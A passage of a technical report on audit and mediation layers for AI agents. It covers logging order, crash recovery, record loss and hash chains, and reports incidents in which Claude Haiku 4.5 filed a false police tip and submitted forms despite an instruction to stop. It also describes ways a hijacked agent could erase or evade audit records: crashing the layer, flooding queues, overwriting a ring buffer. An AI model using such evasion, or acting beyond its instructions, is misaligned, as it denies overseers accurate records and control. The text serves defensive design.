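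The extra protection made the agent less useful. The three benign operations that failed involved starting another process, setting up a separate Python environment and reading a protected configuration file from a program. The effect was larger on longer jobs, where the full system completed 4 of 7 multi-step workflows and both allowlist systems completed all 7.

The count of 2 may make the system look more secure than it is. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, and fixed the flaws he found before adding tests for them. Extending the suite kept revealing new aliases, so a fresh set of attacks might well succeed more often. The attacks were scripts run against one small Python project on a Mac, and the comparison sandbox only approximates commercial ones.

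### What a sound check still admits

Both attacks that beat the full system sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed. The broker correctly identified the address and applied the rule. It also scanned outgoing requests for recognisable secrets, but the scan missed the disguised ones. An operator could prevent this by tracking where secret data goes, or by never giving one agent both the secret and a way to send it out.

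Task-specific policies have a similar weakness when the task is vague. If the user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien produces a broad policy, and a hijacked agent can do anything that policy allows. If two people called Bob have written and the user says "reply to Bob", the policy allows a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user what they meant before it writes the policy.

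A person who reviews a held request may also judge it wrongly. The 14 held attacks in Commey's test count as contained because the simulated reviewer did nothing. When Commey removed the approval step and let those requests through, 18 more attacks succeeded. A real reviewer might be persuaded by the agent's explanation or tire of being asked. The 46 benign operations produced 8 requests for approval, and Commey did not study how accurately people would answer them. Showing the reviewer the real file instead of its alias prevents one kind of deception, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the action is harmful.

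A refusal can also reveal that a resource exists and is protected, and the agent can pass this on in a later call that looks harmless (Chinaei, 2026, *Causality Laundering*). A less specific refusal would reveal less but be less useful to an honest agent. Sapien's refusals identify which argument broke which rule and include the rule's code. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. An operator who expects hijacked agents may prefer general refusals and accept that more legitimate tasks will fail.

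## The order of decision, record and effect

A mediation layer can judge every request correctly and ensure that each judgment applies to the action that runs, but still leave gaps in its log. Complete logging of an agent's actions is also possible in a system that never refuses any of them.

### Refusal without records, and records without refusal

Suppose the invented firm's gateway receives its usual 1,000 requests in a day, refuses 40 and allows 960. It holds each request until it has made a decision, so it satisfies decision-before-effect. But it passes its log entries to a background program that falls behind at busy times and discards 50 of them. That leaves 950 entries for 1,000 decisions, so record completeness fails.

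Suppose the firm replaces the gateway with a recorder that receives a copy of each request while the original continues to its destination. The recorder stores all 1,000 requests with their times and contents, so the log is complete if its scope is the agent's network requests. The 40 requests that the gateway would have refused also take effect. Decision-before-effect fails for all 1,000 effects, because nothing allowed or refused the requests before they went out.

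Neither property therefore implies the other. The gateway's policy has limited the damage, but an investigator cannot account for 50 of the day's requests. With the recorder, the investigator can list all 40 harmful actions but may be unable to undo them.

A designer can still make one property support the other by requiring the layer to write a record before it can act. Whether this works depends on the order of the steps.

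### Three sequences and what survives a crash

The simplest sequence is to act and then log, which conveniently lets one entry contain both the request and the result. A more careful sequence is to decide, act, and then log. In a third sequence, which can be called *write-before-act*, the layer decides, writes an authorization record, acts, and then writes an outcome record.

The table lists what remains if the layer crashes between steps. It assumes that every record written before the crash survives it.

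| Sequence | When the layer crashes | Did the effect occur? | Records that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, log | Before the act | No | None |
| Act, log | Between act and log | Yes | None |
| Decide, act, log | Between decision and act | No | None |
| Decide, act, log | Between act and log | Yes | None |
| Write-before-act | Between decision and authorization record | No | None |
| Write-before-act | Between authorization record and act | No | Authorization |
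| Write-before-act | Between act and outcome record | Yes | Authorization |

Adding a decision limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't make the log more complete. If the layer writes its only entry after the action, a crash between the two leaves an effect with no record, and the log looks the same as if the agent had done nothing. A hijacked agent that can crash the layer, for example by exhausting its memory, can therefore take one damaging action that the policy allows and then do so before the layer records it.

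With write-before-act, every effect leaves at least an authorization record. However, a crash just before the act and a crash just after it leave identical logs, with an authorization and no outcome, so an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the action took place. The entry can still identify the tool, the arguments and the destination, so the investigator knows where to look.

The act can also stop halfway. If the layer crashes while a script is deleting 200 files, the authorization record identifies the script but not how many files it deleted.

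### Why the effect and the log cannot change in one step

The ambiguity would disappear if the effect and its outcome record always happened together or not at all. Databases offer this for their own contents. A *transaction* groups several changes so that after a crash either all of them stand or none does, a property called *atomicity*. If the agent changes a row in the firm's customer database, and the log is a table in the same database, one transaction can cover both the change and its outcome record.

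Sending an email cannot be part of that transaction, because the gateway's disk and the mail server change through separate operations on separate machines. There is always a moment when one has changed and the other has not. Further messages don't remove this gap. The mail server's confirmation that it accepted the email may get lost or arrive after the gateway has crashed, and a confirmation of that confirmation could get lost too.

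Some protocols coordinate changes across several machines. In *two-phase commit*, a coordinator asks each participant to prepare its change and promise to complete it, then tells them all to proceed. The destination must take part and be able to hold a prepared change without making it. Ordinary mail servers and websites don't let outside agents do this. Even then, some effects could not be delayed, because a web request that contains a secret discloses the secret as soon as it arrives.

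*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes a design that allows for this limit. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an independent inventor submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In the design, a protected component checks a proposed action, stores evidence of the check, and then releases an authority valid only for that action. A second component, placed where the effect would occur, independently verifies the authority and uses it up. If it cannot verify the authority, it blocks the action.

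Das requires the evidence to exist "before, or atomically with" the release of the authority. Similarly, a single-use authority must be used up before the effect or atomically with it. When the effect is on someone else's machine, "before" is usually the only option. A crash can then leave the authority used up with no effect, so the action is lost. If the layer used up the authority after the effect, a crash could leave it valid, and the action could happen twice. A lost payment is usually easier to repair than a duplicate one.

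### Resolving an authorization without an outcome

Suppose the gateway allows a refund of $500, writes the authorization record, sends the request to a payment service and then crashes. When it restarts, it finds an authorization with no recorded outcome. The customer may receive $1,000 if the gateway sends the request again, or nothing if it doesn't.

An *idempotency key*, a unique identifier for each refund, makes it safe to resend a refund request. The gateway generates the key and includes it in the request, and the service stores it with the refund. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of paying again. After the crash, the gateway repeats the request with the same key, receives the result and writes the missing outcome record.

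This works only if the gateway wrote the key in the authorization record before it first sent the request. Otherwise the key is lost in the crash and the service treats the repeated request as new. The service must also support such keys and store them long enough to recognize a repeated request. It can avoid the gateway's problem by storing the key and the refund in one database transaction.

Resending the request ensures that the refund happens, but the firm may no longer want it. The approval may have expired during the outage, or an investigator may only need to know what took place. The gateway can instead query the service for a refund with that identifier. If there is one, the gateway can record the outcome. If there isn't, the request may still be on its way, so the gateway cannot yet record that nothing happened.

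A time limit can settle that case. By default, Commey's broker rejects a request whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds off. If a payment service had a similar rule, the gateway could wait until its original request was too old to be accepted, then ask again whether the refund had happened. A second "no" would mean that the refund had not happened and that the original request could no longer cause it.

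Both methods depend on the destination to report truthfully. If a hijacked agent has sent a secret to an attacker's server, the firm can't trust the attacker to say whether it arrived. In such cases it is safest to assume that the effect of an unresolved authorization occurred. The log should distinguish this assumption from a confirmed outcome, for instance by giving the entry the status "unknown".

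### Record-keeping in Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Commey's system uses write-before-act. When the broker allows an operation, it adds an authorization record to the log, runs the operation, and adds a final record with the result. If the broker refuses or holds a request, it adds a decision record. Each entry includes a sequence number, the request and the cell it came from, the decision and its reason, a summary of the resolved operation, a hash of the parameters, and whether the operation ran.

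If the broker cannot write the authorization record, perhaps because the disk is full, it does not run the operation. If it cannot write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already run and the broker cannot undo it.

From this order one can derive what the log guarantees. Let *A* be the number of authorization records, *E* the number of authorized operations that took effect, and *O* the number of outcome records that report success. Every such operation needed an authorization record first. If each authorization permits only one operation, if outcome records are accurate, and if no record disappears, then

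O ≤ E ≤ A.

If the invented firm's gateway worked this way and its log had 960 authorizations, 957 with successful outcomes and 3 with no recorded outcome, between 957 and 960 operations took effect. Only those 3 entries are uncertain, and they can be identified in the log.

The guarantee is stronger for effects than for decisions. Because no operation depends on the record of a refusal, the broker can refuse a request and crash before it writes the entry. The request stays refused, but the log has no trace of the decision. The guarantee also applies to operations as the broker counts them, so when the broker runs a program for the agent, one pair of records covers the whole run, even if the program changes many files.

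Write-before-act doesn't cover effects outside the broker's control. In a test without the cell (the sandbox around the agent), the agent's process wrote to its workspace without leaving an audit record and cut entries from the end of the log. Write-before-act can therefore make a log complete only for effects that pass through the broker, and only if the agent cannot reach the log.

The broker handles one request at a time, so a crash should interrupt at most one operation. A gateway that ran 200 requests at once could leave up to 200 authorizations without recorded outcomes.

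All of this assumes that a record survives once it is written. An operating system usually keeps new data in memory before storing them on disk, but reports success as soon as it has accepted them. The data are safe if only the broker crashes, but the most recent entries can be lost if the power fails. A program can prevent this by *syncing*, which means waiting until the data are on disk before it continues.

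In Commey's system, syncing each audit record is optional, and it was off during the measurements. A power failure could therefore remove the authorization record of an operation that had already taken effect, which write-before-act is supposed to prevent. Commey acknowledges that the log gives evidence of tampering but does not guarantee that final outcomes survive a crash.

The setting also affects how to read the reported speed. A request that does nothing takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds to pass through the broker, excluding the time needed to sync audit records to disk. An operator who wants the guarantee has to wait for at least one sync per allowed operation. Only the authorization record needs to reach the disk before the act. The layer could sync outcome records later in batches, because losing one leaves an unresolved entry rather than an unrecorded effect.

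The broker always syncs a separate list of the requests it has accepted, so that nobody can resend an old request after a restart. After a power failure, this list might include a request that is missing from the audit log. The list would show that the request arrived, but not what the broker decided or whether anything ran.

### What matching records can establish

The firm's engineers can confirm from the gateway's code that each decision comes before the action. A customer or regulator who receives only the logs cannot confirm this order, because the operator might have let the agent act first and backdated the authorization.

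*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) examines what evidence would rule this out. It is an Internet-Draft from August 2026, submitted by an individual without IETF endorsement, and it expires in February 2027. Bradley B, who wrote it, works at 11 AI Blockchain Developments, and the IETF has a patent disclosure on file, with royalty-free terms, for some of the material. The draft draws on experience with a working system but reports no tests of it, so its claims about order are supported only by reasoning.

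As in Zhao's teaching example, matching hashes can show that the firm's authorization record and the recipient's mail log concern the same message. But the hashes would also match if the firm had written the authorization an hour after delivery. B uses *correspondence* to mean agreement between two records, and *precedence* to mean an established order between decision and effect.

Timestamps in the records do not prove the order of events. Zhao's logs show the approval four seconds before the delivery, but if one clock was five seconds off, the delivery may have come first. Whoever controls a log can also enter a false time.

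An operator can sign a backdated record, so a signature does not establish the order either. B calls for each record to state whether it was signed at the time of the decision or later, when someone retrieved it. A signature made at retrieval shows only what the log contained at that point. Linking the records in a hash chain can fix their order relative to each other, but not relative to the effect, which happened outside the chain.

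### Making the effect depend on the decision

One way to show that a decision came before its effect is to make the effect require something the decision produced. Suppose the gateway generates a random 128-bit number when it allows a refund. The payment service accepts a refund only with a number signed by the gateway, and stores the number with the refund. With about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, nobody can guess the right one in advance. If the service's record contains the number, the refund came after the gateway created the number, regardless of what any clock shows.

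B adds two conditions. The number must work only once, because otherwise a single decision would appear to precede any number of refunds, and each would pass the test. The number must also expire, because the test checks that the decision came before the refund, but not how long before. A refund made a year after the decision would still pass, although the reasons for allowing it may no longer hold.

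B recommends setting the expiry time by a rule fixed in advance, such as a multiple of the task's expected duration, so that nobody can choose a convenient deadline afterwards. Too short a deadline would make ordinary work look like a violation. The draft cites a measurement, reported on a mailing list, in which a time limit cut off roughly three quarters of long-running work.

There is a further weakness if the outsider distrusts the gateway's operator, who could generate numbers in advance, let refunds through, and write the matching decisions later. B warns that anyone who compromises the source of these values can make forged claims look verifiable, but it leaves key protection out of scope.

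In a stronger version, the service would store the hash of the complete authorization record, including the random number. Nobody can in practice write a different record afterwards with the same hash, so the exact record must have existed before the refund. The random number still matters, because without it someone who guessed the record's contents could calculate the hash before any decision.

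An idempotency key could give an outsider evidence that the authorization record existed before the refund. The gateway would set the key to a hash of everything in the record except the key itself, and the service would store the key when it makes the refund. The same key would help the gateway recover from a crash. This evidence would cover only refunds that had a key. If the service also accepts refunds without one, the agent could make those without any decision.

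### Timestamps on both sides

If the destination does not store such a value, independent timestamps are an alternative. An outside timestamping service signs the hash of the decision record together with the current time, *T*. The stamp shows that the record existed by *T*. To conclude that the decision came before the effect, an outsider also needs evidence that the effect happened after *T*.

If that evidence comes only from the system that carried out the action, the outsider must again trust a self-reported time. B therefore accepts this method only if both sides have independent timestamps and the acting system obtains its timestamp when the effect occurs.

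The second stamp has to be prompt because a timestamp shows only that something existed by a certain time. An email sent at 10:01 might not get its stamp until 10:05. If the firm wrote and stamped a decision at 10:03, the decision would appear to have come first, even though it was written two minutes after the email was sent.

If neither method is available, B requires the records to carry the label "correspondence-only". This label would be accurate for many agents. When Commey's broker reads or writes a file, it both makes the decision and performs the operation, so anyone who trusts the broker can accept its account of the order. When the broker sends a web request to an ordinary outside service, the service's log can confirm that the request arrived, but the log contains no value from the authorization record, so an outsider who does not trust the broker can establish only that the two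 logs agree.

### Refusals in enforcing and advisory deployments

Refusals are simpler when they actually prevent the action, because there is then no effect to put in order. B distinguishes two kinds of deployment. In one, the same component decides and enforces, so the effect can occur only through the decision. In the other, called *advisory*, the acting system may go ahead regardless of the decision.

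In an enforcing deployment, 40 refusal records are good evidence that 40 actions did not take place by that route. In an advisory deployment, they show only that the decision point returned 40 refusals. Some of the actions may have happened anyway, before or after the refusal, and an outsider would need the destination's records to find out. B therefore calls for every record to state whether the component that produced it also enforces decisions.

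A deployment can move from one category to the other during an outage. Suppose one of the platforms that fail open waits five seconds for the policy service, then sends the email without a decision, and the policy service refuses the request a second later. The service then writes and signs a refusal record that is authentic and accurately reports its decision, even though the email has already been sent.

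B argues that operators should sign and keep refusals as carefully as approvals. Software that writes a record only when an action occurs leaves no record when the layer refuses an action or grants permission that the agent never uses. The draft claims that refusals are the records people need most often and keep least often, but offers no figures.

Held requests need a record too. B's rule is to write one on entry into every state that someone may later have to reason about. If the gateway writes nothing until a reviewer answers, a request that has waited for three days looks the same in the log as one that never arrived. An entry made when the hold begins distinguishes the two, although it doesn't show whether anyone is working on the request. The authorization record in write-before-act does the same for an operation in progress.

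### A false police tip found after 72 days

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that it discovered only after its models had acted. In one, on July 18, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model was running a test on randomly selected websites. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, stopped the automated testing process, and told the police on October 7.

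The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, which draws on Anthropic's disclosure of October 9. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page had not described any suspect, and left the name and contact fields empty. The police website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

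Anthropic concluded from a transcript of the run that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Like the invented firm's recorder, the transcript was good enough to reconstruct the event but did not prevent the submission. It was of no use to the police until someone at Anthropic found the incident.

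A decision point would have helped only with a suitable policy. The test's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, so a gateway that enforced exactly those instructions would have let the tip through. A gateway that held every form submission to an unfamiliar site for review could have stopped it.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did have an instruction to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that it submitted forms several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. A layer that relied on the model to announce the final step would have let those submissions through. An egress proxy could have held any request that sent form data, whatever the model expected.

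Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three earlier incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic explains that access was in fact available because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and that Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

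Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. This blocks every outside request, including harmless ones, before it has an effect, regardless of how quickly anyone reads the transcripts. US officials responded on October 9 by saying that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times. A company can do this only after it finds an incident, so how soon it can notify them depends on how quickly someone reads the transcripts.

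## How audit records are lost

An investigator can learn about an action from a log only if the record of that action survives until someone reads it. Software has to detect the action, create a record, place it in a queue, write it to a file on disk and eventually move the file to an archive. A record can be lost at any of these steps, and often nobody notices because the agent keeps working as usual.

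### Events that never produce a record

Some events leave no record because no logging code runs when they happen. The 5 requests that the invented firm's script sent around the gateway were lost this way. Mediation layers can have such gaps too. In the pseudocode for Son's Governed MCP, the gateway records every refusal except those it makes because the language model that judges tool calls is unavailable. The accompanying text describes logging as unconditional, so the running code may differ. If it follows the pseudocode, an outage that blocks every tool call also leaves no record of what the agents attempted.

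An attacker can deliberately create a gap in the audit record. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recording what programs do on Linux. One is to attach a tracer to each program, but a program can have only one tracer at a time. A malicious program can occupy that slot itself and keep the logging tool out.

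Other systems record only a sample of events. A random sample of one event in ten can still give a good estimate of how many emails an agent sends, but there is a 90% chance that it omits any particular harmful email. Some tools instead infer activity by comparing copies of the file system made at intervals, and Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker who acts between two copies may leave no evidence.

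### A queue that fills up

Writing to disk is slow, so logging code often puts each record in a queue in memory for a separate program to store later. If *a* records arrive per second and the program can store only a smaller number, *w*, per second, a queue with room for *B* records fills after *B*/(*a* − *w*) seconds. From then on, if the system discards records that don't fit, it loses a fraction 1 − *w*/*a* of the new ones.

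If 700 records arrive per second and the system can store only 500 per second, a queue with room for 1,000 records fills in 5 seconds. After that, the system loses about 29% of new records. A queue twice as large would take 10 seconds to fill, but the loss rate after that would be the same.

*Ellipsis* (2022) reports lost records in Linux Audit, the logging system built into the Linux kernel. The test ran a control task for a small drone 100,000 times at each of four speeds, from 100 to 400 runs per second. Linux Audit lost events at every speed above 100 runs per second, although its queue had room for about 50,000 entries. The paper's proposed alternative lost none.

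Houssel and colleagues found much larger losses in research systems that record activity across a whole computer. They ran workloads with a known number of events, such as starting a program 50,000 times, and counted how many of those events each system captured:

log loss = (1 − events captured / events expected) × 100%.

Four of the five systems turn events into a graph of which programs affected which files. These four lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. One of them, CamFlow, captured every program start but lost about 95% of events in the network and file tests. The fifth system, eAudit, lost no events in any workload and increased processor time by 5.9% in the network test and 12% in the file test. It writes a plain stream of events without building a graph, and gives each processor core its own queue.

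This suggests that a logging system should store a simple record first and analyze it later. The percentages don't apply to an agent gateway, which handles far fewer events than a kernel. The researchers also kept each system's default settings, so tuning might have reduced the losses.

One busy program can also crowd other programs' records out of a shared queue. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) describes NoDrop, which gives every thread (a separately running part of a program) its own buffer. A gateway could similarly give each agent its own queue. This would protect other agents' records from an agent that floods the log, but the flooding agent could still hide its own next action unless the gateway made it wait.

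Suppose the invented firm's gateway writes one record per request through a shared queue. The queue overflows in a busy minute, and the gateway drops 30 of the day's 1,000 records, 28 for allowed requests and 2 for refusals. The log records 932 allowed requests and 38 refusals. All 40 refusals still take effect, because the gateway blocks a request whether or not its record is kept.

The firm should not conclude that any given harmful action has a 97% chance of being in the log, because queues overflow when traffic is heaviest and a hijacked agent can cause heavy traffic. It could fill the queue with a burst of harmless requests, then send a harmful one so that its record is lost.

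### Writers that overwrite each other

When several programs add records to the same file at once, each has to find the end of the file and write there. If two programs find the same position before either has written, the second to write can overwrite the first one's record. Records that only partly overlap leave a *torn line*, which contains a fragment of a record or a mixture of two.

In Jing's main benchmark, which ran its cases one at a time, the full system's log had every expected entry. In a separate test with simultaneous writers, the log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. It also contained 12 torn lines.

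Jing then changed the software so that each writer locks the file, adds its record in a single operation and syncs it to disk. After this change, the log lost no records in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long as before.

The loss rates depend on how often writes coincide, so a system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would probably lose a much smaller share of its records. But a log that is complete in sequential tests may still lose records when several agents work at once.

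Jing's system looks up approvals in its log, so losing a record could also weaken its control over actions. If the lost record marked an approval as used, the system might accept that approval again.

### Records held in memory

A *ring buffer* is a fixed area of memory that software fills from start to end and then overwrites from the start. The software must copy each old record elsewhere before a new one replaces it, or the old record is lost. Son's gateway keeps its log in a 4 MB ring buffer, which holds about 30,000 records. When the buffer is full, the gateway moves the oldest records to storage at the next checkpoint, a periodic save.

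This design is faster but can lose records. Adding a record in memory takes 0.73 microseconds, but a power failure can erase every record that the gateway has not yet moved to storage, potentially about 30,000.

At 2.8 model-checked calls per second, the buffer takes about three hours to fill. Malformed calls can fill it much faster, because they are refused at the first check, before the rate limit applies, and still produce records. By Son's timings, that check and the log entry together take 0.83 microseconds, so the 30,000 refusals needed to fill the buffer take about 25 milliseconds to process, plus the time to send the calls. The paper does not specify what happens to new records if the buffer fills before the next checkpoint. If they overwrite the oldest ones, an agent could erase the record of an earlier action by sending enough malformed calls.

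Son considered writing to storage at every decision to link the log across restarts, but postponed it because each write takes about 1 millisecond, which is slow compared with 0.73 microseconds. However, an allowed call already waits about 360 milliseconds for the model's verdict, so storing its record first would add only about 0.3%. Avoiding that delay hardly seems worth the risk of losing the record. Storing refusals immediately would slow them down far more, but the gateway could store those in batches because no effect depends on them.

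### Rotation and reading

Log files keep growing, so operators usually *rotate* them, which means starting a new file at a certain size and eventually deleting the oldest. If the invented firm keeps five files of 10,000 records each and receives 1,000 requests a day, its log goes back at most 50 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. After a similar delay, the firm would have no record of the incident unless it had archived the old files elsewhere. Rotation can also lose new records, because some tools copy the current file and then empty it, and any record written between those two steps is lost.

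A record can also be in the file but missing from every report. The software that reads Jing's log skips malformed lines without warning, so an investigator would never learn of the torn ones. Jing recommends a separate health check that counts them. The count alerts the operator that the log is damaged, but doesn't recover the lines' contents.

### Missing records and thin records

Operators sometimes *redact* records, removing names, addresses or message texts to protect privacy. A redacted record still exists but may contain too little to be useful, so *Auditable Agents* measures missing records and missing fields separately.

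The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. If *S* is the set of relevant actions and *C* is the set of those with at least one surviving field, then

action coverage rate = |*C*| / |*S*|.

*Record fidelity* measures how much survives about the actions in *C*. For each action *s*, let *N*(*s*) be the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and *R*(*s*) the fields that an auditor can recover from the log. Record fidelity is the average, over all actions in *C*, of

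|*N*(*s*) ∩ *R*(*s*)| / |*N*(*s*)|.

If the relevant actions are the effects of the firm's agent, *S* has 965 members. The log covers 932 of them, or 96.6%. Of the 33 effects missing from the log, 28 had records that were lost in the queue and 5 came from the script. If the relevant actions are instead the gateway's 1,000 decisions, the log covers 970, or 97.0%.

The 2 lost refusals don't lower the 96.6%, because a refused request has no effect, but they can still matter to an investigator. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that tries to send an email, is refused, changes the text and then gets approval. Without the record of the refusal, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working around the policy.

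Suppose that reconstructing each effect requires five fields: the tool, the recipient, the content, the user and the result. The firm redacts the recipient in 200 of the 932 records and keeps everything else. Coverage is still 96.6%, and record fidelity is (732 × 1 + 200 × 0.8) / 932, or 95.7%. An investigator who wants to know whether the agent emailed anyone outside the firm cannot use those 200 records, even though both figures are high.

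*Auditable Agents* proves that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every record that could supply it, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

Logging a hash of a field, as Commey's broker does for each operation's parameters, is a compromise between keeping the field and deleting it. An investigator can check a suspected value against the hash but cannot read the original from it.

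Some information about who did what may survive outside the log. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. When four to six agents contributed to one output, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The signal can help establish which agent wrote a passage, but not which tool the agent called or where it sent the text.

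### Stopping the agent or losing the record

When a mediation layer cannot log an action, it can make the agent wait, refuse the action, or go ahead without a record. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, leaves this choice largely to the organisation. Its control on logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert designated people within a set time and to take further actions of its own choosing. Examples of these actions include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating records. An organisation can therefore comply with the control and still lose records, as long as it alerts the designated people in time.

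A stricter, optional addition to the control requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless the organisation has another way to log, according to Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*.

Linux Audit offers a similar choice. The kernel holds a limited number of waiting records, 64 by default, and when the queue is full it waits for a set time (*auditctl(8)*). If the queue is still full after that, the kernel follows a failure setting, which has three values (Grubb, 2015, *AUDIT_SET_FAILURE(3)*). With 0, the kernel skips the record and continues without reporting anything. With 1, the default, it sends the record to the general system log. With 2, it halts the machine.

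Even the strictest value doesn't guarantee that a record reaches the disk. Grubb (2013) explained in *What constitutes -f failure?* that the setting covers only problems in the kernel, such as a full queue, a lack of memory or a failure to pass records to the program that stores them. That program has its own error settings, so an administrator who tells the kernel to halt on failure can still lose records if the storage program is set to carry on when the disk is full.

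Linux Audit also counts the records it discards when its queue overflows. If the firm's gateway had such a counter, it would show 30, and the firm would know that the gateway had made 1,000 decisions but kept only 970 records. The firm would still not know which decisions were missing. The counter would not include the script's 5 effects, because the gateway never had records of them.

An operator can calculate how much waiting slows the agent. In the earlier example, 700 records arrive per second and the system can store 500. If the agent has to wait for space in the queue, it slows from 700 actions per second to 500, a reduction of about 29%. The operator has to choose between this slowdown and losing about 29% of the agent's new records.

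An agent that sends emails or refunds can usually wait briefly without harm, so it makes sense to keep the records. For the drone, *Ellipsis* warns that running the control task less often could do considerable harm, so losing some records may be safer.

If a layer stops agents when it cannot log their actions, an attacker can halt every agent by filling the disk. Any layer that fails closed has this kind of weakness. An operator can limit the disruption with a reduced mode that lets agents read public documents during a logging failure but holds emails and payments until the gateway can record them.

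## How a hash chain works and what it detects

The invented firm's queue dropped 30 of 1,000 records, and nothing in the remaining 970 looked wrong. Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, which makes changes to stored records easy to detect. Whether an auditor can also notice lost records depends on when the gateway numbers the records.

### Building and checking a chain

In a hash chain, the logging software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it. If r_i is the i-th record, its hash is

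h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple chain that starts from the word "GENESIS" and stores two hashes with each record, its own and its predecessor's.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy function can show the steps. Suppose each record is the amount of a refund in dollars, and its hash is the last three digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (amount). Starting from h_0 = 100, five refunds give this chain:

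| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 7 × 100 + 20 = 720 | 720 |
| 2 | $35 | 7 × 720 + 35 = 5,075 | 075 |
| 3 | $500 | 7 × 75 + 500 = 1,025 | 025 |
| 4 | $15 | 7 × 25 + 15 = 190 | 190 |
| 5 | $40 | 7 × 190 + 40 = 1,370 | 370 |

To verify the log, an auditor starts from 100 and repeats the calculations. Record 1 gives 720, which matches the stored hash. The auditor uses 720 to check record 2, gets 075, and continues in the same way to 370. If a result differs from the stored hash, the chain is broken at that record.

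The toy hash function is easy to fool, unlike a sound one, because it would give record 3 the same hash whether the refund was $500 or $1,500.

The software must also turn the same record into the same bytes every time. If two programs write the fields in different orders, they get different hashes even though nobody has changed the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a common log format for agents, therefore prescribes one exact way to write out a record before hashing it.

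### Six tests of the chain

Suppose someone changes the third refund from $500 to $50. The auditor calculates 7 × 75 + 50 = 575, but the stored hash is 025, so the check fails. If the editor also replaces the stored hash with 575, the check fails at record 4, which now gives 040 instead of the stored 190. The editor has to recalculate every later hash to avoid a mismatch.

Deleting record 3 also breaks the chain. Record 4 now follows record 2 and gives 7 × 75 + 15 = 540 instead of 190. If someone swaps records 2 and 3, the $500 refund comes right after the $20 one and gives 540 instead of 025.

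A hash chain alone does not detect the deletion of its most recent records. If someone deletes records 4 and 5 from a chain of five, the other three still verify, because no record depends on a later one.

The chain also fails against someone who controls the whole log. That person can change the third refund to $50 and recalculate the hashes as 720, 075, 575, 040 and 320. An auditor who sees only this version will find no mismatch.

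Finally, suppose the agent also made a $900 refund after the third one, and the record of that refund never entered the log. The log still contains the same five records and ends in 370, so it passes verification.

In some chains, such as those in Sharif's format, each record contains the previous record's hash but not its own, so no hash covers the last record until another one follows. Anyone with access to the file can edit that last record unnoticed unless the software has signed it.

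### Signatures, checkpoints, numbers and counts

Commey's broker signs every record, including the previous record's hash. Someone without the signing key can recalculate the hashes but cannot sign the changed records, so edits, deletions and reorderings remain detectable. But signatures don't reveal whether records have been removed from the end of the chain, because the remaining signatures are still valid. They also don't prevent anyone who has the key from altering records and signing them again.

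A *checkpoint* is a copy of the chain's latest hash held by a party who does not control the log. If a customer received the hash 370 before the rewrite, the new version won't match it because it ends in 320. A single checkpoint covers the whole history before it. If two logs end in the same hash, the last record and the hash before it must be the same in both, since otherwise two different inputs would share a hash. The same reasoning applies to each earlier record, back to the start.

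A checkpoint doesn't protect records written after it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety layer for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, but only one per mission in a simulator. Commey's broker returns each record's hash and signature to the agent's cell as a receipt, which can serve as a checkpoint. But a hijacked agent could discard the receipts for its own harmful actions, so someone else should keep copies.

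A *sequence number* in each record makes a deletion easier to locate. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service whose verifier reports gaps in the sequence separately from wrong predecessor hashes and altered records. But deleting records from the end of the log leaves no gap, because the remaining numbers are still consecutive.

A *signed count* is a signed, periodic statement of how many records should exist. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) specifies a version for syslog, a common system for sending log messages between computers. The sender transmits a signed block containing the number of the first message it covers, the count of messages (up to 99), and a hash of each one. If a block starts at message 1,001 and covers 50 messages, but the collector has only 48 of them, two are missing and the block contains their hashes. This test doesn't work for a collector that is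 meant to receive only some of the messages, because a missing message may not have been intended for it.

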